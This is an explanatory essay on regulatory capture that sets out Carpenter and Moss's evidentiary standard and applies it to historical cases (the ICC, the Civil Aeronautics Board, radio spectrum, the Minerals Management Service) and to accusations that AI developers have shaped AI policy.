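# How to tell whether AI policy has been captured by industry: standards of evidence and their application

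## What is regulatory capture, and why is AI policy accused of it?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A captured regulator may keep new competitors out of a market, or it may weaken, delay or fail to enforce rules that would have protected the public. William Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, dates the idea to the years just after the Second World War, though people worried about corporate influence over government long before then. Scholars first developed the idea by studying American railroads and later applied it to airlines, banks and drug companies. In the 2020s, capture became a common accusation in arguments about artificial intelligence.

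In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that "capture" is often used as a synonym for corruption, influence or regulatory failure. Lobbying alone is not capture, and a regulator can fail because it is short of staff or makes a mistake. Carpenter and Moss reserve the term for cases in which an industry intended to push policy away from the public interest and acted on that intent.

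### From the railroads to Stigler

The US Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads, under pressure from farmers and commercial shippers after years of high and discriminatory freight charges. Five years later Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to the railroad president Charles Perkins and advised him to use the Commission rather than seek repeal of the law that created it. Olney reasoned that the courts had already cut back the Commission's powers, so its supervision was almost entirely nominal, but it satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railroads. He expected it to lean further toward the railroads' views as it aged, becoming "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" and protecting the companies from harsher laws.

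Writers on capture have quoted this letter ever since. It is frank, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves little. It records what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, and it is not direct evidence that the Commission came to share the railroads' view. To find out whether it did, one has to look at the Commission's decisions.

Samuel Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) starts from the idea that an agency needs political friends to protect its budget and powers. (Marasmus is a medical term for wasting away.) Until the First World War the Commission found them among farmers, shippers and presidents. In the 1910s, some twenty years after Olney's letter, it still refused most of the railroads' requests for higher rates, which fits poorly with what he wrote. Around 1920 the old supporters lost interest or influence, and the Commission turned to the railroads.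 From 1924 to 1929 it held freight rates at about 165 per cent of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices stood at about 140 per cent. Huntington saw the gap as what the Commission gave in return for railroad support, although the railroads' own costs could account for some of it.

His evidence on trucks is harder to explain away. In 1932 the Commission acknowledged that shippers were hardly asking for truck charges to be regulated. The demand came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rather than maximum charges for their new competitors. The Commission endorsed regulation anyway, and railroad representatives helped to draft the bill. Most truckers opposed it at first and all the main farm organisations opposed it throughout, but Congress passed it as the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. This evidence documents a request, a motive and an action, which is much more than a prediction.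 Huntington wanted to keep regulation but abolish the Commission as an independent agency, giving its executive functions to the Secretary of Commerce and setting up separate commissions for rail, road and water inside the Commerce Department.

Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, turned this kind of story into a general pattern in 1955. He proposed that regulatory commissions pass through gestation, youth, maturity and old age, losing their vigour along the way. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2014) objects that the ageing metaphor misleads, because it suggests that agencies decay from within when Bernstein was describing firms that take them over. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight agencies over their whole lifetimes and reported results contrary to the theory's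 prediction. Weingast (1978) argued that the process can also reverse, with a captured agency reviving once a large group of voters starts to reward politicians for taking an interest in it, and he found some tentative support in the agencies' budgets. Bernstein himself conceded in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that scholars had rarely studied what regulation did to firms or consumers.

Huntington and Bernstein described agencies that began with a public purpose and lost it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that most agencies had no such purpose to begin with. He wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought there were few exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

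Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell. Firms lack the state's power to compel, but an industry can profit from that power in four ways: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Control over entry is usually worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since the board was created in 1938. In return for such favours, the industry provides votes and resources such as campaign contributions. The public pays higher prices, but each person loses too little to make it worth finding out about the policy and fighting it.

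He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These results fit an interest-group theory, but they also partly fit a public-interest theory, since a state has good reason to keep heavy trucks off bad roads. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are the most telling, because road wear does not explain why those states allowed 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railroad station but only 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more and therefore competed with the railroad.

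Stigler's article became the standard reference on capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Even admirers think he overclaimed. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists this first among the article's weaknesses and cites his most famous sentence as the main example. The economist Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's model, holds a milder view. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. A rule that is harder for small firms to comply with favours big firms, whether or not any of them asked for it. For example, large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones do, and many small banks closed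 under the burden of the 2010 financial reforms.

### Where an industry can act on policy

Companies can influence policy at several points. Legislators write statutes, which set out duties and penalties, often in general terms. Agencies then write rules that fill in the detail, and officials enforce them by inspecting, investigating and fining. Much of the substance may be in technical standards, which specify how to test a product or manage a risk. Expert committees write these standards, and their members usually include company employees. The European Union's AI Act relies on such standards, and a company that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover.

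Scholars disagree about whether "capture" includes legislation. Posner limits the term to firms subverting an agency, and excludes laws that a legislature wrote to serve an industry in the first place. Carpenter and Moss include both, partly because a statute that favors an industry from the start is very hard for later administrators to correct. Much of the dispute over AI policy concerns bills rather than the conduct of established agencies, so under Posner's definition many of the accusations would not be about capture.

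A few terms recur in these disputes. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators and officials directly, through meetings, draft text and testimony. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law.

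Preemption can quietly exempt companies from state laws without anyone having to repeal them. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking regulators, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised.

### Two opposite charges

Critics of AI companies accuse them of two things that pull in opposite directions.

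One charge is that developers ask for regulation because it will burden their rivals. This is called entry-barrier capture, and the charge applies Stigler's theory to a new industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate subcommittee to set up an agency that would license the most capable models. Skeptics thought an established firm was trying to keep competitors out of its market. Safety tests, audits and reporting duties cost money, and a company with billions of dollars can absorb costs that might stop a start-up or a group that gives its models away. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made this kind of accusation against Anthropic.

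The other charge is that developers weaken the rules that would bind them. On this account, companies lobby to narrow a bill's duties, lower its penalties or delay its start date, and they back federal preemption to remove state laws without accepting anything as strict in return. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. They observe that most discussion of capture in recent decades has been about this kind, and that it has little in common with what Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler warned about.

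The same company or bill can face both charges. A federal law might impose tests that only large developers can afford while also cancelling stricter state laws. Someone who alleges entry-barrier capture has to show that a rule is stricter than the public needs or too heavy on the wrong firms, while someone who alleges corrosive capture has to show that it is weaker than the public needs. Both claims depend on a view of what the rule should have been, and people in AI policy disagree sharply about that. Because they disagree about how dangerous the most capable models are, some see a barrier to entry in a rule that others consider a sensible precaution.

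### What a mistake would cost

Findings of capture can affect policy. In the 1970s and 1980s, American politicians of both parties, from Ted Kennedy to Ronald Reagan, used the theory to argue for deregulation, and the government dismantled rules on air travel, long-distance telephone calls and interstate trucking. Railroads had sought the trucking rules in the 1930s. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume, Philip Wallach counts this among the most politically influential episodes in social science and thinks the public gained from it.

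Success of that kind encouraged a habit that Carpenter and Moss complain about. People allege capture, often on thin evidence, and then tend to demand that the government abandon the regulation rather than reform it. Capture alone does not justify repeal, because an industry may have shaped a rule in its favor and still left it better than no rule at all. If the industry wanted to weaken the rule, repeal would give it more of what it wanted. A mistaken finding of capture could therefore deprive the public of a safety law that worked, whatever the companies that supported it hoped to gain.

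An accusation of capture can also harm debate before anyone has tested it. Wallach argues that people who call an agency captured no longer have to explain why a particular policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy starts to look like a tool of special interests. Any side in AI policy can use this tactic. Opponents of a safety bill can point to the developer that endorsed it, and supporters can point to the developers that fought it, without either group saying much about what the bill would do.

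The opposite error is to dismiss a true charge of capture. If a licensing rule really does protect established developers, customers keep paying for that protection and some competitors never start. If companies have made a safety law ineffective, the harm may be harder to see, because the law still exists and the public believes someone is watching. Olney made the same point in his advice to Perkins, that supervision could be almost entirely nominal and still quiet the demand for real supervision.

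## What must be shown before a rule can be called captured?

Because both errors are harmful, Carpenter and Moss tie their definition of capture to a standard of evidence. The full definition requires that an industry, by its own intent and action, steer regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward its own. It can do so in the law itself or in how officials apply it, so habitually lax inspection could qualify as well as a statute.

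The words "consistently or repeatedly" exclude an isolated decision that happens to favor industry, but Carpenter and Moss set no number. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would be enough, and finds that scholars have no accepted way of counting. This makes the definition hard to apply to AI policy, where an accusation often concerns a single bill. Carpenter and Moss also use "regulated industry" as shorthand, and accept that a labor union or an activist group could twist regulation at the public's expense too.

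From the definition they derive three things that an argument for capture ought to provide:

1. a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what would serve the public that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from the public interest and toward the industry;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

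Carpenter and Moss call a case with all three the gold standard. People can still argue from less, but they should be careful about how much they claim to have shown.

### A model of the public interest

Carpenter and Moss do not settle how to measure the public interest. Some people would measure it by what voters and their representatives repeatedly choose, others by comparing costs and benefits. Either measure is acceptable if the person alleging capture states and defends it, so that readers can dispute it.

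Many accusations of capture don't meet this demand. Engstrom's *Corralling Capture* points out that people can frame virtually any policy as serving the public. If a critic says only that AI rules should promote innovation, or safety, no particular bill could contradict that. Opponents could check a more specific claim, such as that yearly outside audits of large AI models would prevent more harm than they cost.

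In ProMarket in 2016, Carpenter suggested one workable measure: the intent of the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. A researcher can compare an agency's conduct with the job the legislature gave it. This measure is much less useful when an industry is accused of shaping the statute itself, as is often the case with AI. Carpenter also warned that an agency can depart from its statute for reasons unrelated to industry pressure, and that regulation is not captured merely because its costs exceed its benefits.

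Accusers often offer their disappointment with the result instead of a model. Coglianese observes that people on the left tend to see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right tend to see it in strict laws that burden small businesses and new competitors. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) used 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to study who applies the label. She argues that losers in a policy fight often use it differently from winners, and she hypothesised that organisations that fail to get their way are more likely to call the process captured.

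### A shift toward the industry

Engstrom's central point is that every argument about capture rests on a counterfactual claim about what regulation in the public interest would have looked like without the capture. Coglianese draws attention to another counterfactual. He notes that influence, unlike lobbying, cannot be observed directly, because it is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done if the industry had not lobbied them.

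A hypothetical case shows why an accuser needs both comparisons. Suppose a legislature would have required AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year, but the developers lobbied against this and the final law requires an audit every three years. The developers influenced the law and saved money. If yearly audits would have caught dangerous faults that less frequent audits miss, the developers moved the law away from the public interest. But if audits every three years catch just as many at a third of the cost, the lobbying improved the law and the charge of capture fails.

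Good evidence of a shift would include earlier drafts, recommendations from an agency's own staff, the agency's enforcement record, and rules from similar jurisdictions where the industry had less influence. Instead, people usually offer evidence that the industry benefited.

Stigler argued in 1975 that researchers should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that this method can hardly fail, since all regulation redistributes income and so produces winners. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but a rule can also survive because the American system makes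 any law hard to change, or because the public supports it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) find the same weakness in correlations between an industry's wishes and an agency's decisions, since the two may agree for several reasons other than capture.

It can be hard to say whether a rule benefits an industry, because the answer depends on what the rule is compared with. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken proposed standards, so that companies pay billions of dollars to comply instead of tens of billions. The companies are better off than under the original proposal but worse off than with no regulation.

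### Action, intent and effect

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, an accuser must show that the industry, or some part of it, knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and that the push worked. Accusers very often leave out what the industry did and intended, and Carpenter and Moss suspect this is because such efforts are hard to document. Letters, draft clauses, testimony and meeting records can show what a company asked for and why. An accuser also needs some sign that officials changed course as a result, such as a clause that entered a bill only after a company supplied it. Huntington's account of the 1935 trucking law includes much of this evidence, since the railroads both asked for the law and helped draft it.

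It is enough to show that the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, because nobody can rerun a legislature as an experiment to establish the cause with certainty.

People often cite motive instead of this evidence. Almost every company would gain from some change in the rules that govern it, so motive alone cannot distinguish captured rules from others. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbors heard a son quarrel bitterly with his father a few days before the father was murdered, the police have reason to investigate the son but not grounds to convict him.

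Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they also exclude cases in which an industry profits from an official's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the industry. They concede that they may miss some real capture this way, but they think false accusations are far more common.

Critics also point to access through meetings, hospitality, and people who move between companies and agencies. Heims and Moxon (2024), in *Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture*, tested a claim of this kind against the British records on Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Politicians and journalists blamed capture, and the press investigated Professor Langman, who sat on the expert committee that advised the British drug regulator on safety. He was also a consultant to Merck on Vioxx and led a Merck-funded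 trial of the drug.

Heims and Moxon used process tracing, breaking a causal claim into steps and checking each one for evidence that rival explanations would not predict. They confirmed that Langman stood to lose from tough action against Vioxx and that he had access to the discussions. In 2001, because of his expertise, the chair asked him to stay in the room while the committee considered new safety concerns. But he had to withdraw from the decision, and the committee recommended stricter warnings on the label. Across thirteen regulatory steps between 1999 and 2004, Heims and Moxon found no sign that he had decisively swayed his colleagues, although they had minutes rather than full transcripts and could not exclude informal persuasion. They reached this result even though their definition of capture is looser than Carpenter and Moss's, in that it does not require proof that the industry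 intended the outcome.

### Keeping rivals out and weakening the rules

An accuser needs the same kinds of proof whichever way the industry pushed, but has to look for them in different places. For entry-barrier capture, the evidence is often in the text of a licensing requirement or in the applications an agency turned down.

Corrosive capture can happen when officials draft a rule or later, when they apply and enforce it. An accuser can measure it against the legislature's intent as well as the public interest. Some firms escape strict rules without changing them, as when a bank chooses its legal form so that the least demanding regulator will supervise it. Corrosive capture can leave little trace, because it may consist mainly of an inspection that nobody carried out. Engstrom suspects that scholars have been looking for capture in the wrong place. American agencies must publish proposed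 rules and invite comment, but many of their decisions about individual cases, including decisions not to enforce the law, receive far less scrutiny.

Moss and Carpenter think, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, that attempts to reduce regulation are probably now considerably more common than attempts to expand it. Fewer agencies today regulate a single industry, and more deal with health, safety or the environment across many industries. Companies can also unite more easily behind lower costs, which help them all, than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others.

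Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can judge legislators at repeated elections and cannot judge an agency in the same way. A company that persuades a legislature to drop an AI bill may still have captured policy, but its critics have to consider the possibility that the legislators were doing what voters wanted.

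### Weak and strong capture

Capture may do a little harm or a great deal. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the regulation is still worth having despite the industry's influence, and strong if it is not. They express the difference in a short formula. B stands for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, and C for the loss from capture, whether through lower benefits or higher costs. The Greek letter η (eta) is the cutoff, the net benefit that a policy must reach to be preferable to the alternative. Capture is strong when

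B − K − C < η

Put another way, capture becomes strong once C exceeds B − (η + K).

Suppose a rule would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and the alternative is no rule, so η is zero. Without capture, the public would gain 40. The table shows what happens at two levels of capture.

| Loss from capture (C) | Net benefit of the captured rule | Kind of capture | Public's gain or loss from repeal | Public's gain from undoing the capture |
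|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | Weak | −25 | +15 |
| 50 | −10 | Strong | +10 | +50 |

When C is 15, the industry has taken part of the rule's benefit from the public, but repeal would take away the remaining 25 too. Weak capture therefore calls for repair. When C is 50, the public would be better off without the rule, though it would gain still more if someone could undo the capture. Moss and Carpenter accept either repair or repeal for strong capture. Where companies have badly weakened a regulator, they suggest replacing it with a more effective one, as the US Interior Department did with its offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

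The verdict depends on what could replace the rule. If the legislature could pass a different law with a net benefit of 30, then η is 30, and the rule that yields 25 falls below the cutoff. Replacing the rule then makes sense, but abolishing it without a replacement would still be a mistake.

The formula also separates the harm that capture does from the amount of influence an industry has. If a rule had benefits of 500 and costs of 60, an industry could destroy 200 of the rule's value and still leave the public 240 better off, so the influence would be pervasive but the capture weak. If the benefits were only 62, a loss of 5 would make the capture strong. A rule with benefits of 50 and costs of 60 is a bad rule even without any industry influence.

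Nobody can just look up these numbers. C depends on the same counterfactuals as the rest of the argument, and B is especially contentious in AI policy. Two people who agree on everything a company did to a safety bill might still disagree about whether the capture was weak or strong, because they estimate differently how much harm the bill would have prevented.

Engstrom explains that the distinction between strong and weak capture affects which reforms people favor. Someone who believes in strong capture might want to abolish agencies or stop Congress from delegating so much power to them, while someone who finds weak capture will be more interested in how to design an agency and how courts should review its decisions. Engstrom is very skeptical of reforms that assume strong capture, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

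### The Civil Aeronautics Board

To Carpenter and Moss, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over entry to the airline industry seems to be the American case closest to their gold standard. Congress set up this system in 1938, and for four decades federal regulators decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares.

Borenstein and Rose (2013), in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*, report that the Board never relaxed the refusal of new national carriers that Stigler had noted, and that the sixteen carriers that existed in 1938 kept their routes. The Board allowed some smaller airlines to serve smaller communities, but in 1978 those airlines still accounted for less than a tenth of domestic traffic. An established carrier that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. By 1958, 23 of the hundred busiest routes were effectively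 monopolies, and another 57 were each shared by two airlines.

Economists who criticised the Board had a clear model of the public interest, in which fares stay close to the cost of flying. They also had an unusually good counterfactual, because the Board did not regulate flights within a single state. In 1965 Michael Levine found that an unregulated airline charged $11.43 to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65, although the route was only 59 miles longer and used the same type of aircraft. Theodore Keeler later estimated that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 per cent above long-run competitive costs.

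These comparisons are good evidence that policy had moved away from that model. The evidence that it had moved toward the airlines' interests is more mixed, because high fares did not produce unusually high profits. The airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, leaving many seats empty. By the early 1970s they filled less than half their seats on average, while carriers on the unregulated California routes had filled over 71 per cent in the early 1960s. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines added more flights and their costs rose again. The Board also used profitable routes to support weaker carriers and to reward airlines for serving unprofitable places.

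Sitaraman (2025) starts from a different model of the public interest. In *Written Testimony of Ganesh Sitaraman*, he told a Senate subcommittee that the Board existed to provide stable, nationwide service and to stop the industry from collapsing into a monopoly, and that it largely did this well. He pointed out that the four largest airlines' share of passengers fell from 81.9 per cent in 1939 to 58.6 per cent in 1972. Anyone who accepts the aims he describes will see less of a shift to explain.

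Falling fares after deregulation do not settle the matter either. Borenstein and Rose calculate that inflation-adjusted revenue per passenger-mile fell by 2.0 per cent a year in the decade after 1978, compared with 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before. Using the Board's last fare formula, they estimate that fares in 2011 were about 26 per cent lower than they would have been under regulation, a gain to consumers of roughly $31 billion that year. But the formula is based on planes flying 55 per cent full, and by 2011 they were 83 per cent full. Adjusting for this turns the gain into a slight loss. They warn, however, that the formula may understate the benefits, since deregulation may have made airlines more productive.

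Carpenter and Moss conclude that "the proof remains elusive" on whether the airlines were responsible for the Civil Aeronautics Board's policies. They note that people made all the claims needed to show capture, some of them at Senate hearings in 1975, where a Justice Department official testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favor the companies they supervised. Congress later abolished the Board, and the scholarship that followed made it easy to assume the case was proven. But the evidence that the airlines caused the Board's policies is weaker than the evidence that those policies raised fares.

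The airlines wanted the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, and the Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation* quotes an executive who told Congress that they sought protection from "destructive competition". But many officials also feared ruinous competition during the Depression, and they wanted a strong aviation industry for national defense. Congress had also seen a reform fail disastrously in 1934, when the Army briefly took over the airmail. Congress might therefore have passed a similar law without prompting from the airlines.

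Critics of the Board's next forty years have relied heavily on results and on access. Technology Liberation Front's *Remembering What Regulatory Capture Looked Like* (2011) argues from benefit, calling the Board's record "the very definition of regulatory capture" because the Board admitted no new national carriers, allowed no price competition and suited the existing airlines so well that none wanted deregulation. The historian Thomas McCraw, whom the post quotes, was more careful and thought it unclear whether Congress had meant to create a cartel.

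The airlines courted their regulators. A paper for the Business History Conference, *Airlines, Regulators, and “Unusual Hospitality”*, describes free holidays for officials and their wives in places such as Honolulu and Paris. Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* recounts how the Board's chairman, Robert Timm, took an expenses-paid trip to the Bahamas with executives from several airlines in 1974, and how the scandal became a symbol of capture. Timm's Board had also proposed tighter limits on charter flights, apparently to help two struggling carriers. But he already sided openly with the industry, so it is hard to tell whether hospitality changed any of his decisions. Nor can his conduct in the 1970s explain why the Board had been turning away new national carriers since 1938. The airlines also asked for higher fares in the early 1970s, but the Board was setting fares according to costs,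 and it would have had grounds to raise them anyway because fuel prices were rising and planes were emptier.

The end of the system is also hard to reconcile with a thoroughly captured agency. The Board began relaxing its own controls in 1976, and Congress abolished most of them in 1978, after the airlines' opposition had split and then given way. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, argued that theories of capture neither predicted nor explained this very well. He proposed that Congress and agencies generally try to serve the public, that private interests sometimes mislead them, and that such mistakes tend to be discovered and corrected. A defender of the capture theory could reply that the Board changed because presidents appointed new people to run it, which is little evidence of whom it had served before. Answering that would require examining the Board's decisions on would-be airlines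 to learn what the established carriers asked for, what the staff advised, and whether the members changed their minds.

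## How can capture be told apart from expert advice and from interests that coincide?

Stigler would infer a policy's purpose from its effects. By this rule, if a safety law leaves large AI developers with fewer competitors, someone probably intended that effect.

Noll objects that every regulation produces winners, which is as true of good rules as of bad ones. A ban on lead paint enriches companies that make other paint, but their gain is not evidence of why the government banned lead.

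Stigler said his theory would be contradicted if a group with large gains and low political costs lost to a group with smaller gains and higher costs. But that only tests which group won, and the winner's policy may also have been the best one for the public. Decker and Moss (2014), in *Capturing History*, warn that if historians use the theory to infer that an industry was behind a rule, economists can't then cite that history as evidence for the theory.

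Carpenter and Moss use a 1987 study to show how far researchers have taken Stigler's rule. In it, the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South, which they called "predation by regulation". They anticipated the objection that the uneven costs were innocent by-products, and answered that the agencies' enforcement had made the imbalance worse than necessary. Needlessly uneven enforcement is better evidence of capture than uneven costs, since an agency that cared only about safety would have little reason for it, but it doesn't show that the large firms asked for such enforcement.

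### Other reasons why an industry gets its way

Suppose an agency drafts a rule that requires AI developers to run ten safety tests on every new model. A large developer meets the officials and objects to one of the tests, and the final rule requires only the other nine, which saves the developer money. Capture would explain this, but so would several other things, and each would leave different evidence.

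The developer may have given the agency useful information, for example that the tenth test flags harmless models and misses dangerous ones. If so, there should be data that outsiders can check, and experts with no stake in the outcome should tend to agree once they see it. The agency should also refuse the developer's requests when the evidence for them is poor, and change its mind when a university or a safety group brings good evidence. Officials in a captured agency would be more likely to accept the developer's claims without evidence, or to stand by their decision after independent experts had refuted the developer's data.

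The interests of the developer and the public may also coincide, and the agency would have dropped the test anyway. In that case, staff notes from before the first meeting might record doubts about the test. Groups that gain nothing from the change might have asked for it too, and regulators in countries where the developer did no lobbying might have made the same choice. The most useful evidence comes from other issues, on which the developer and the public want different things. If the agency sides with the developer on those as well, coinciding interests become a poor explanation.

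Officials may also be doing what voters or legislators want, in which case enforcement should change with elections and public opinion even while the industry's lobbying stays much the same. In American mine safety, for example, new laws generally follow accidents that make the news, and critics of the Mine Safety and Health Administration think the agency resists the mining companies only briefly after each one, because they dominate it. According to Moss and Carpenter, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how the agency responded to accidents and found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence, and that public attention to mine safety also mattered. Wallach explains that it matters which account is right because more public-spirited regulators could prevent accidents if the companies control the agency. If voters have instead elected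 a government that favors business, the agency is striking the balance its political superiors want. Companies lobby legislators too, though, so an investigator who finds that the agency was following its instructions still has to ask where they came from.

If the officials are simply making mistakes, some of those mistakes should cost the industry money, and the officials should correct them when someone points them out. A run of errors that all favor the same companies is harder to explain by chance. A rule can also begin as a mistake and become captured later, if the companies that profit from it knowingly fight attempts to fix it.

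Inertia is a better explanation for a rule surviving than for a rule changing, so it would not account for the missing tenth test, though it might explain why nobody restores the test five years later. If inertia is the cause, rules that no company defends should last about as long as rules that companies like, and attempts at reform should fail for ordinary reasons such as a crowded legislative calendar or a veto. If capture is the cause, there should be signs of companies working to block the reform.

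Capture and expert advice can occur together. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, models an industry that can influence a regulator in two ways. One is pure rent-seeking, which only pulls the regulator toward the industry's preferences. The other does this too, but also produces information that improves the regulation. In the model, the chance to win the regulator over gives the industry a reason to produce more information. A politician therefore does best to appoint a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than the politician is, but whom useful information can sway. If real agencies work like this, showing that a company supplied good evidence does not rule out capture.

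### How an industry can gain from an honest regulator

Two mathematical models show how companies can benefit from regulators who are trying to serve the public. In *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2014), the political scientist Nolan McCarty considers policies so complex that the regulated companies understand them much better than the government does. The regulator can pay to develop its own expertise or rely on what the companies know. Because learning independently is expensive, even a regulator who cares only about the public will rely on the companies to some extent, which they can use to their advantage. Wallach reports that McCarty calls the resulting gains "expertise rents". The legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry. One intuitive reason is that companies will tell more to a regulator they don't expect to use the information against them.

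Outsiders would see an agency that listens mostly to industry and often decides in its favor. In the model, such an agency can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

Wallach doubts two of the assumptions behind McCarty's results: that a regulator who spends enough can accurately predict a regulation's effects, and that companies fully understand the harm their activities cause to others. The second assumption fits AI badly, since developers are often surprised by what their models do. A regulator gains much less by deferring to a company that doesn't know the answer either. Moss and Carpenter add that complexity does not always make a regulator dependent on companies. In American drug regulation, they argue, the approval process itself generates enough information to overcome the problem.

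Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asks whether an agency that no company has captured might still favor large firms. His model is general, but he applies it to the approval of new drugs. As evidence about a drug comes in, the agency decides at each point whether to approve it or wait for more, which is an optimal stopping problem. Waiting makes the agency less likely to approve a bad drug, but it also keeps a good one from patients, who put political pressure on the agency to hurry. Carpenter assumes that some groups of patients are better organized than others and that the drug companies are not organized at all.

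For example, when a disease has no treatment, patients are desperate, so the pressure is strong and the agency approves the first drug on relatively little evidence. When a second company brings a better drug, patients already have a treatment, so the pressure is weaker and the agency waits longer. The first company gets a quicker decision than its rival, although neither has lobbied anyone. Carpenter also finds that companies that submit many applications can expect faster approval, even if their products are no better.

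A researcher who applied Stigler's rule to these approval times would conclude that the established companies had captured the agency. That would be wrong, because companies have no political influence in the model. A model can only show that the inference is unsafe. To find out whether this one describes a real agency, one could check what the delays depend on. If Carpenter's explanation is right, delays should be shorter for diseases whose patients are well organised and lack treatments, whereas if the companies have captured the agency, delays should be shorter for companies that spend more on politics.

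### The Federal Radio Commission in 1927

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided against opening more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which limited the number of channels available to new stations. Scholars came to regard the decision as a classic case of capture, in which existing stations had kept out competitors. The economist Thomas Hazlett was the main proponent of this view, and according to Wallach he relied heavily on one source, the magazine *Radio Broadcast*.

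Decker and Moss went back to the historical record and found that many other groups had opposed a wider band, for reasons of their own:

- Radio engineers worried that the new channels would cause interference.
- Manufacturers feared that existing radio sets would become obsolete.
- Amateur operators did not want to lose more of the usable spectrum to commercial stations.
- Listeners wanted to keep costs down and reception good.

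*Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), the introduction to this part of Carpenter and Moss's volume, describes the broadcasters as among the least unified groups on the question, and some of the strongest support for expansion came from them.

Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero". There is no sign that broadcasters tried to exert improper influence, and they hardly needed to when so many other people were asking for the same decision. The public arguments are enough to explain what the Commission did, though private persuasion might have left no record.

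The agreement of so many groups does not prove that the Commission was right. Most of them had a stake in the equipment and frequencies of 1927, and no organisation represented the people who might later have started or listened to new stations. A critic could still argue that the decision harmed the public in the long run. Such harm would make the decision a mistake or a poor trade-off, but blaming the broadcasters for it would require a different kind of evidence.

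### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, an agency of the US Interior Department, leased offshore land to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue, and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Government investigators had already found that agency employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, concedes that at first glance the agency was perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history.

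The misconduct was real, but most of it took place outside the part of the agency that regulated safety. Carrigan explains in *Reform in Real Time* that the main reports concerned a group of roughly fifty employees who collected payments from companies in oil and gas instead of cash. Investigators accused nineteen workers, nine of whom had received gifts. The agency managed its revenue work from Colorado, while its safety regulators worked mainly near the Gulf, particularly in Louisiana. The Regulatory Review reports Carrigan's conclusion that the two units were separate in both location and function. The gifts therefore do little to explain why the agency failed to prevent the spill.

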